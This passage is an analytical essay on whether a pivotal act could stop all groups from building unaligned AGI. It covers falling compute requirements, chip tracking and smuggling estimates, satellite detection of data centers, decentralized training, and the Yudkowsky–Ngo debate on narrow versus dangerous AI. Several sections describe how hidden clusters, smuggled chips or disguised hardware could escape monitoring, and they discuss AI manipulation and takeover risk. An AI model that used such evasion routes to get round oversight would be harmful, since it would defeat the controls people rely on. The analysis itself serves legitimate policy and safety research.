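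Shared methods have the opposite effect because they make every group harder to stop. For example, one group might publish a way to train on ordinary hardware, lowering the act's reliability from 99.99% to 99% per group. The chance of stopping all 1,000 groups would then fall from 90% to 0.004%, assuming the groups are otherwise independent. Publishing methods also lets people with little skill reuse the work of highly skilled people.

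Controlling new chips also does nothing about chips that people already own. The research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each counts as one H100 (the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit), a million chips would be enough for at most ten groups when an AGI needs 100,000 chips, 1,000 groups when it needs 1,000, and 62,500 groups when it needs 16. These are upper limits, because they assume that the chips are divided evenly among people who want to build an AGI and know how. The number of possible unseen groups therefore depends mostly on how much computing an AGI requires.

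### How fast the requirement falls

*Is a pause enforceable?*, the post that announced Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that governments may be able to enforce a ban on dangerous AI as long as training one takes a great many chips, and then lose that ability once the number falls below some breaking point. This would put the truth between the views of people who think a ban needs only political will and those who think nobody can ever stop technical progress.

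For a rough idea of how soon this could happen, suppose the first AGI is built with 100,000 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A group that could train an AGI on 16 H100s would escape even that rule. The number of H100s needed would have to fall by a factor of 6,250, which takes log(6,250) / log(g) years if it falls by a factor of g each year. Researchers measure g in different ways.

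The slowest commonly quoted rate is a factor of 3 a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) treats as the standard reference. The 2024 paper's data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text. The rate therefore leaves out most of what developers have gained from later stages of training.

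Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of about 6. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a single scale of ability to them. They then assumed that a model's ability C follows the equation

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the amount of computation used in training, k is how much ability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

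This result is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives about 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means the requirement isn't falling. When the researchers looked at the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, their central estimate rose to 9. They also assumed the rate is the same for small and large training runs, because they didn't have enough data to check.

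MIRI's estimate uses little of this modeling. For each level of ability, its author took data from 2023 to 2025 and drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. Across all levels, the computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgment gave a factor of about 60. For the following year, the author expected a factor of 20, lower than the headline figure of 60, with an 80% chance that it would lie between 2 and 200.

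These estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much improved methods contribute to the most capable models, and they left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing model with less computation, using any method. Catch-up is more relevant to unseen groups, since they would be following a project that had already shown that AGI is possible.

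| Yearly fall in required computing | What the rate measures | Years from 100,000 chips to 16 | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 8.0 | 11,000 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate for the most capable models | 4.9 | 2,800 |
| 16x | MIRI, median catch-up rate | 3.2 | 390 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average catch-up rate | 2.1 | 28 |

At any of these rates, the fall from 100,000 chips to 16 would take less than a decade. The starting figure is only an illustration, but raising it to 10 million would add only 2.6 years at a factor of 6 and 4.2 years at a factor of 3. Better chips would shorten all these periods, since the table includes only improvements in training.

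Yudkowsky estimates that AGI would stay in very few hands for up to two years. After two years, the requirement would be around 11,000 chips at the slowest rate and well below that at the faster rates. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become much harder to find below about 10,000 chips.

### How far to trust the fast rates

The higher figures deserve some suspicion. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for single levels of ability range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 30,000. The method always picks the model with the lowest estimated computation, so an underestimate can set the trend. An inefficient early model can also distort it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated computation, but training had not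 become ten times more efficient in that week.

Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper with the factor of 6, argued in the comments that the result depended mostly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The post's author removed both and got a weighted average of 44 and a median of 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still considered the rates too high as measures of catch-up, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests and because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more computation after training. But he agreed that a factor of 3 is too low.

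The two then made similar forecasts. They took a score just below one that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached in September 2025, and predicted how far the computation needed to reach it would fall in a year. The author expected it to fall to about a twentieth, and Shah to about a thirteenth. Shah warned that even this would overstate what he means by catch-up. Since he began by doubting the method and still predicted a drop by a factor of about 13, the lowest rates are hard to defend, at least for catching up on test scores.

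Shah's point about reasoning models also limits what the table can show. A group that trained an AGI on 16 chips would still have to run it, and if each task takes a lot of computation, 16 chips might make it too slow to be dangerous. The post's author answered that the cost of running a model is usually small compared with what a malicious group can spend, and cited work in which each successful computer exploit cost about $24. Shah replied that models are still far from the point where such costs stop mattering.

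Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing certain statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. This matters somewhat for unseen groups, because they can copy a published dataset as easily as a published algorithm but can't copy data a company keeps private.

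A successful pivotal act might also slow the fall. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a literature review and small tests by a team at the University of Chicago. The team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. If this holds for future advances, shutting down the large projects would also cut off most of the improvements that small groups rely on. A commenter on the MIRI post made a similar argument about distillation, saying that if cheap models get their abilities from expensive ones, somebody has to build the expensive ones first. A project that kept its AGI private would prevent others from distilling it.

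Neither point helps with methods that are already public. Small groups could keep using them, and if even a few capable researchers continued, Yudkowsky's condition that software progress stop everywhere would not be met.

### Published models and training over the internet

A group doesn't need to train an AGI if another developer releases one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough chips can run it and change it. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones. The length of that lag matters a great deal, because once an open-weight AGI existed, the groups to stop would also include the many that could run one but not train one.

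Making the published model safe might not help for long. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent. If the safeguards of an open AGI were as easy to remove, many careless users could run it without them, even if its developer had been careful.

The computation needed to match an open model also keeps falling after its release. A MIRI author compared two open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computation. The comparison covers only two models from one company, and the newer one had the advantage of reasoning at length, but the difference fits the faster rates in the table.

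Yudkowsky's open-source collaboration would need a way to train a large model without owning a large data center. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, and ordinary internet connections are slow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies linking several of their own data centers from volunteers pooling their machines over the internet. Only the volunteers add new groups to worry about.

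*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest volunteer training run so far. Each participant trained a separate copy of the model for 30 steps, then shared a summary of the changes that was more than 146 times smaller than the full update. Software scored the contributions and chose which ones to include, so anyone could join without the organizers having to trust them. The finished model has 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, admitted only approved participants and produced a model with 10 billion parameters.

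Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, so the volunteers were more than two and a half years behind even an open model. Each participant was also expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are built for data centers, not home computers.

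*Agora* (2026) describes a run that came closer to using ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The system splits the model across the machines, so no participant ever holds all of it.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations and the *Agora* model about 3 × 10^22. Four of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Volunteers have therefore reached about half of the strictest limit and about a two-thousandth of the loosest.

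These projects were visible, since they advertised for participants and published their results, and an investigator could have joined. But stopping such a run would mean reaching hundreds of people in many places, none of whom owns much computing hardware. A secret group could also use the published techniques to link a few small sites of its own. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this kind of evasion.

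### The case that AGI will need visible resources

The leading developers are moving toward larger sites. When Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* appeared, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis drew 350 megawatts, enough for about 350,000 H100s at the roughly one kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The company planned to expand it to 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as one of the world's largest aluminum smelters draws. Epoch expected companies to build sites of several gigawatts before distributing training across sites. The distributed run it sketched would still use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites.

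If AGI requires anything like this, very few groups will be capable of building it for some time, and everyone will know where they are. Yudkowsky's five other actors would then be large companies or states. Whoever carries out the act would still have to overcome their resistance, but wouldn't have to search for them.

This is good evidence about who can build the first AGI but much weaker evidence about who can build the tenth, because the leaders use so many chips to do what nobody has done before. The volunteers behind Covenant-72B had no large data center, yet they matched a model that had been among the leading open models less than three years earlier. An unaligned AGI doesn't have to be the best AI in the world to be dangerous, so groups far behind the leaders could still build a dangerous one. It would have to contend with any stronger systems that already existed. People disagree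 about whether those systems could contain it, and Barten expects attackers to have the advantage.

A better reason for optimism is that the number of chips needed to train an AGI can't fall below some minimum, whatever the training method. If that minimum is 50,000 chips, a million unaccounted-for chips could supply at most 20 unseen groups, each with a site that is hard to hide. If it is 16 chips, so many groups could exist that a pivotal act would have to reach nearly every chip.

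Nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the requirement for transformative AI, but its method gives an upper bound, an amount that should be enough. To get closer to a central estimate, Epoch lowered the results by scaling them around 10^25 operations. That adjustment is a judgment about how much too high the bound is, and it doesn't establish the minimum. The proposed legal limits differ a thousandfold, probably because of the same uncertainty and different views of how much research governments would be willing to give up.

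The rates in the table can't settle the matter either. They describe a few years of progress on existing systems. The fall from 100,000 chips to 16 extends them to an AGI that nobody has built, and to a scale at which nobody has tested the assumption of a constant rate. The fall might stop after the first factor of ten, and an act aimed at large clusters might then be enough. That possibility matters a lot to someone who wants only to improve humanity's odds, but an act that meets Barten's "no-one, ever" standard has to work even if AGI turns out to need very few chips.

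## Could the hardware be found and kept out of use?

Anyone who tries to reach nearly every chip must know which chips could train an AGI and where they are, and must then stop people from using them to train one.

### Which computers count?

Yudkowsky's readers soon asked what his nanomachines would melt. One asked whether they would target every computer that can do more than about 10^15 operations a second, and how a swarm of tiny machines would identify a computer.

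Whether a chip exceeds a limit of that kind can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. Nvidia's H100 does just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which puts a single chip over the limit. But a chip's peak speed usually halves when the numbers are twice as long, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. With 16-bit numbers, the same H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second, which is just under the limit. Whoever wrote the rule would have to choose a number format and also deal with people who link several permitted chips together.

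Another commenter pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs. The commenter remembered a paper from about five years earlier in which a group of ordinary processors kept up with the GPUs of the time, though it was written entirely by employees of Intel, which sells such processors. The commenter also expected chip designers to react, since they could work out how the nanomachines tell a GPU from a permitted chip and then design an AI chip that passes as a permitted one. To stop such chips, the nanomachines might have to destroy many more of today's chips, including those that companies use to run their supply chains. Destroying more computers would slow AGI further but also do more damage to the economy.

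The first reader also asked about computing spread over many homes, as in SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The *Agora* run, which mostly used consumer graphics cards, has since borne out this objection on a small scale.

Yudkowsky agreed that the first strike might not be enough, but answered that anyone who could carry it out could also take the further steps. An AI that can build machines that travel safely over the whole Earth, find the GPU farms and melt them could probably have those machines melt other things too without much more difficulty. A credible threat to do so might even be enough.

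This seems right, since a system that can inspect every object on Earth could probably keep up with new chip designs. But it leaves the AI to solve every problem of identification, and the reader who asked about the 10^15 limit still didn't see why destroying some computers and sparing others would be dramatically easier than alignment. Yudkowsky's limit of one networked GPU per system helps a little, because the machines wouldn't have to judge how dangerous each chip is on its own. They would still have to recognize a GPU and notice when somebody connects two of them.

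People without nanomachines have to find chips through company records, customs data, photographs and inspections. How much they can learn from these sources depends on the stage of a chip's life cycle.

### From the factory to the owner

AI chips are easiest to track when they are made. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all specialized AI chips, and the earlier stages of production are similarly concentrated. A government with access to that company's records could learn about most new chips before anyone had used them. The main gap is China, which has its own supply in Huawei's Ascend chips, but this gap is modest so far. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, and the US share at 72%.

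Outsiders who can't see the factory's records have to estimate how many chips exist. Epoch AI does this from company earnings, analysts' reports and prices, for dedicated AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The count excludes gaming cards and ordinary processors, which the objections to "melt all GPUs" were largely about.

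By the end of 2025, the five designers had sold chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of those were running. It assumed that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale, and did not count running chips separately.

These totals are good enough for studying the industry but far too coarse for finding a hidden project. A 5% error in the total would be a million chips. The gap of 4 million between chips sold and chips running could also include several hundred thousand stolen ones, because a stolen chip and one waiting in a warehouse look the same in the totals. Telling them apart would require tracking individual chips.

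Concentrated ownership makes the hardware easier to find. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could ask these five companies for their inventories and inspect their sites. The other 29% is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch has linked only some of them to a named owner.

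In theory, a rule that tracked every new chip from the factory would cover most of the world's AI computing power within a year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and if the total stock grows at the same rate, about 60% of it is always less than a year old. The older chips would still exist, but as a shrinking share of the total. If the act stopped chip production, as most versions of it would, that share would stop shrinking.

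### How many chips go missing

Smuggling is the best test so far of whether a government can keep track of chips that someone wants to hide. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia developed to comply with the earlier rules.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand, and expected larger operations later (CNAS 2023). Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) described smuggling on a scale that significantly undermines the controls, with a median estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024 and a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

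The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher again. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

The researchers made two estimates, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. For the first, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this total. In one, prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The researchers then assumed that journalists and investigators had noticed about a quarter of all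 diverted computing power. That alone would imply a total of 1.1 million, but they also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived in China, which brought their median estimate down to 530,000.

For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of vendors on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. They put the number of vendors in 2024 between 38 and 150, and each vendor's sales between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors, they got a median of 700,000. The two medians are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips may appear in the evidence for both.

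The assumed detection rate matters most. Nobody has measured it, so Epoch AI based it partly on the rates for other crimes, such as tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and used a range of 10% to 80%. Even 80% would be low for a pivotal act. If ten independent groups were building an unaligned AGI and the enforcers had an 80% chance of finding each one, they would find all ten only 11% of the time. At 25%, the chance of finding all ten would be about one in a million.

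The comparison is rough, because the 25% is a share of smuggled computing power and comes from an enforcement effort that was far from all-out. CNAS notes that smuggling American technology into China has rarely led to penalties. A coalition that believed human survival was at stake would presumably try much harder. On the other hand, selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the vendors could look for customers fairly openly and reporters could telephone them, while a secret AGI project would have no reason to advertise.

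A smuggled chip has escaped the American authorities, but the Chinese government may know where it is or could find out. If China took part in the prevention, many of the 660,000 chips might turn up in known data centers. The estimate is therefore a better measure of how well one country can track its chips abroad than of how many would stay hidden from all governments at once.

Comparing records has exposed some of the largest discrepancies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and the smuggling estimate allows for the possibility that none went to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists another case, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion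 of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures can suggest that this many chips are missing, but they can't show where the chips are.

Such discoveries also tend to come late. The American authorities put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public. The smuggling researchers expect detection to be easier than interception because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. That helps a prosecutor, but preventing an AGI requires finding the chips before a group finishes training on them.

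Better shipping records could close part of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied diverted chips using six months of government records. It counted only chips named in the documents, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the problem. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States certify chip distributors, require approved shipping companies, and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would make it harder to divert a chip on its way to the buyer, but would do much less to stop the buyer from moving or reselling it later.

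That would require the chip itself to report where it is or what it is doing, or an inspector to check. The rules have not moved steadily in that direction. The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, three months after imposing it, and the researchers who studied smuggling describe the written American export controls as looser since then. Looser controls reduce the reward for smuggling, but they also let more chips go abroad legally, where the seller has less reason to watch them.

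### What a data center gives away

A large group of chips is much easier to find than a single chip, because it needs a building, a lot of power and cooling. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. Cooling and other overhead raise that to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier inventory also based on public data, covered more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025.

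Epoch's researchers usually begin with a news report, a company announcement or a permit, and then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. (In China the substation is often inside a building of its own.)

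The fans also show roughly how much computing is going on inside. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and found almost exactly that figure in a permit. Where it could check its estimates against other evidence, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But it was badly wrong about a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it mistook the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

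This method works well on companies that aren't hiding. They announce their sites, apply for permits and want investors to know how much they are building, so the method's accuracy on them doesn't show how often it would find a builder who avoided publicity. A large site would still need cooling and power, and would take time to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land, so a watchful government should have many months of warning.

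Even sites in less open countries are visible to some extent. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the Horinger site would have about 100,000. This is encouraging evidence that sites of that size can be found, though Huawei may not have been trying to hide this one.

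Coverage of the whole world is much less complete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its inventory included 46% of all AI computing power in operation, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. In September, the inventory had listed 86 sites and covered 44%. Adding 13 sites raised the share by only two percentage points, probably in part because companies kept installing new chips.

The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers mostly work from the largest sites downward and, with some exceptions, leave out data centers that opened before 2024. A government could also use its own records and spies. But the researchers also say that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

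The number of chips a 100-megawatt site can hold depends on the hardware. Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts for its 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each, and the five largest sites range from 0.81 to 1.27 kilowatts each. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold between about 79,000 and 124,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 100,000 is about the size at which Epoch's coverage becomes weak.

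In August 2024, a cluster that size would have been the largest in the world. The largest then was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. Two years ago, everyone in the industry would have known about such a site, but it could now be one of many medium-sized data centers. It is as easy to see as before, but there are far more buildings like it to check. Amazon's standard design also has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The researchers expect such designs to become less workable as chips use more power in less space.

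### What the chips are doing

Finding a data center doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so others had about three quarters of the computing power in operation. Some of that belonged to rival AI developers such as Google and Meta, but much of it served other customers. AI companies also rent computing power from cloud providers, and the details for a given site are often secret. An AGI project could therefore be running in a data center whose location is known.

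Monitoring power consumption helps only a little. A data center typically averages 60% to 80% of its capacity, because chips stand idle or need maintenance. A meter can show that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering millions of customers' questions, since either can keep them busy all day.

The most detailed plan for dealing with this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips by combining supply records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Participating countries would then gather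 almost all AI chips in monitored sites.

At these sites, inspectors would have to check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues want the chips to report this automatically through tamper-resistant mechanisms, which still have to be developed. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Keeping the hardware out of use would permanently require many people, any of whom could make a mistake or take a bribe.

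Like the GPU-melting machines, the plan starts with the chips, so nobody has to know which groups want to build an AGI. Its methods overlap, so a site missing from the supply records may still appear in the power data, and an employee may report a site that appears in neither. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they designed it themselves, and no government has tried the whole system. They also warn that better AI methods, or more chips spread among more owners, could make robust monitoring impossible, and that both become more likely the longer governments wait.

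### How much could stay hidden

Even small gaps in accounting for the hardware matter. Suppose governments can account for 99% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The missing 1% is 200,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000 or 12,500 clusters of 16. The stock has grown since then, and if it has kept pace with the growth in sales, it reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026. A missing 1% would then supply twice as many clusters.

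One percent may be optimistic, since the median estimate for smuggling into China alone is about 3%, or 660,000 H100-equivalents. However, a coalition that included China could probably recover many of these.

The table divides the 200,000 missing chips into clusters of different sizes. The last column gives the time each cluster would take to do 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training above this limit, which is about a quarter of their estimate of the operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The times are based on the H100's 8-bit speed and assume that the chips do useful work half the time.

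| Chips in the cluster | Power for computing | Clusters from 200,000 chips | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 81–127 megawatts | 2 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 8–13 megawatts | 20 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.8–1.3 megawatts | 200 | 12 days |
| 16 | 13–20 kilowatts | 12,500 | 2 years |

The last column shows how long investigators would have to find each cluster before it completed 10^24 operations. It doesn't show how soon a cluster could build an AGI, because nobody knows whether that many operations would ever be enough. A cluster of 16 chips would need to stay hidden for two years to do as much training as a cluster of 1,000 does in less than two weeks. Small projects are harder to see, but they give investigators more time, at least until better methods reduce the number of operations a project needs.

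Projects with several hundred thousand chips are the easiest to find. They draw hundreds of megawatts and take many months to build, and private researchers already track the largest ones closely using satellite images and public documents. A major government would be very unlikely to miss one, though it might misjudge who was using it and for what.

A determined government could probably find a cluster of around 100,000 chips, and the Horinger site suggests that outsiders sometimes can too. The evidence is much thinner for smaller clusters. A cluster of 10,000 chips draws perhaps a fifth as much power as a small city, as do plenty of ordinary factories and data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hidden sites become much harder to find at about this size. Finding such a cluster would depend on good supply records or on someone revealing it.

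Satellite images and power data probably wouldn't help find 1,000 chips or fewer, and 16 chips use about as much electricity as a few homes with everything switched on. The only method that could work reliably at this scale is to track each chip from the factory onward and keep checking that it is where it should be. Governments could start doing this for new chips, since so few companies make them, but they can't do it retroactively for the millions already sold.

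## Can an act be strong enough to work and still safe to attempt?

Part of the appeal of "melt all GPUs" is that an AI might find the small clusters of chips that inspectors and satellites would miss. But an AI that can search the whole Earth and destroy what it finds could also do enormous harm. Many people therefore hope for a weak pivotal act, which would stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI but require only an AI too weak to be dangerous.

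Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no such act exists. His argument has three premises:

1. Stopping everyone else from building AGI takes great power over the world, because the other developers don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as whoever is trying.
2. An AI that can supply that much power is not safe through weakness.
3. If a harmless AI were enough for the job, people could probably do it now without one. They can't, so the job must need abilities well beyond theirs.

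He concludes that whoever performs a pivotal act will have to run a system that could kill everyone but is designed not to. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

The builders also can't train the AI by letting it fail repeatedly at the act itself, as they could with a video game, because people would notice failed attempts to burn all GPUs. The AI has to learn good behavior on safe practice tasks and then keep to it on a far more dangerous one.

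The argument concerns single acts. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes it at length but would rather reach the same result through many institutions.

### Does prevention take that much power?

The record of sabotage supports Yudkowsky here. One critic of pivotal acts considered whether a laboratory could use AI to hack its competitors and wipe their data, and pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program and destroyed perhaps 10% of its centrifuges. That result might please a spy agency, but a pivotal act has to reach every adversary. Companies also routinely keep backups away from their networks to guard against criminals.

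Other acts would need less force. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed two that Ngo had suggested. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to run a joint project without either suspecting the other of secretly racing. The other was to frighten the world's main decision-makers into holding AI back by giving them arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger.

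Yudkowsky replied that countries would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that any monitoring they did agree to would fail once the know-how spread. He also asked why anyone would wait for AI to do this, since the AI would contribute so little, though he asked that nobody try it now because it would backfire badly. He classed sufficiently compelling arguments as superhuman manipulation, which he considers just about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

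That last reply seems too quick, because an experiment that other laboratories can repeat may frighten a government without manipulating it. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI persuading humanity to step back voluntarily, using superhuman skill but no deception or mind control. The commenter called this a big ask, though probably a smaller one than coherent extrapolated volition. But an audience may be unable to tell honest persuasion from manipulation when the persuader is much cleverer than they are.

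The power an act needs depends on how many people resist it. If every government wanted to stop AGI, enforcement would mostly require inspections and records. Yudkowsky's premise is most plausible for a project that acts alone against everyone's wishes.

### Could a narrow AI supply the power?

Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was to have an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He expected AIs to become very good at understanding the world before they became very good at seeking power, so there might be a period when they could do this research safely.

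Yudkowsky thought using an AI to solve alignment would demand more alignment than other pivotal acts. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considers both more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He expected any workable approach to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it doesn't strictly need.

Ngo answered that an AI could be more intelligent than people but less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals over long periods. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of having goals. An AI trained only to prove theorems might become far better than any mathematician and still have no goals in the outside world.

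Yudkowsky conceded part of this with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. People might then save the world with a shallow system that had memorized a huge number of patterns from other proofs. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. Outside the thought experiment, there is no known theorem whose proof would save the world.

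Yudkowsky thought alignment research was much further from theorem-proving than Ngo did. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge scientific work. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be less dangerous than one doing active science, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only that kind of analysis.

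His general reason is that skills overlap. Developers can't train a system to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones, though they could perhaps train it to refuse to drive the blue ones. He likewise expects the methods that make an AI good enough at engineering to save the world to make it good at taking over the world too.

Ngo suggested limiting how long an AI can stay on task. If it were trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days, it might forget what it was doing when run for a month. Yudkowsky said he would use such a limit but wouldn't rely on it. As he remembered it, researchers had trained a model called Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens and found that it could handle about 4,000. If the same factor of ten applied to an AI trained on three-day experiments, it would stay on task for a month. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by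 a factor of a hundred, which would extend that to most of a year.

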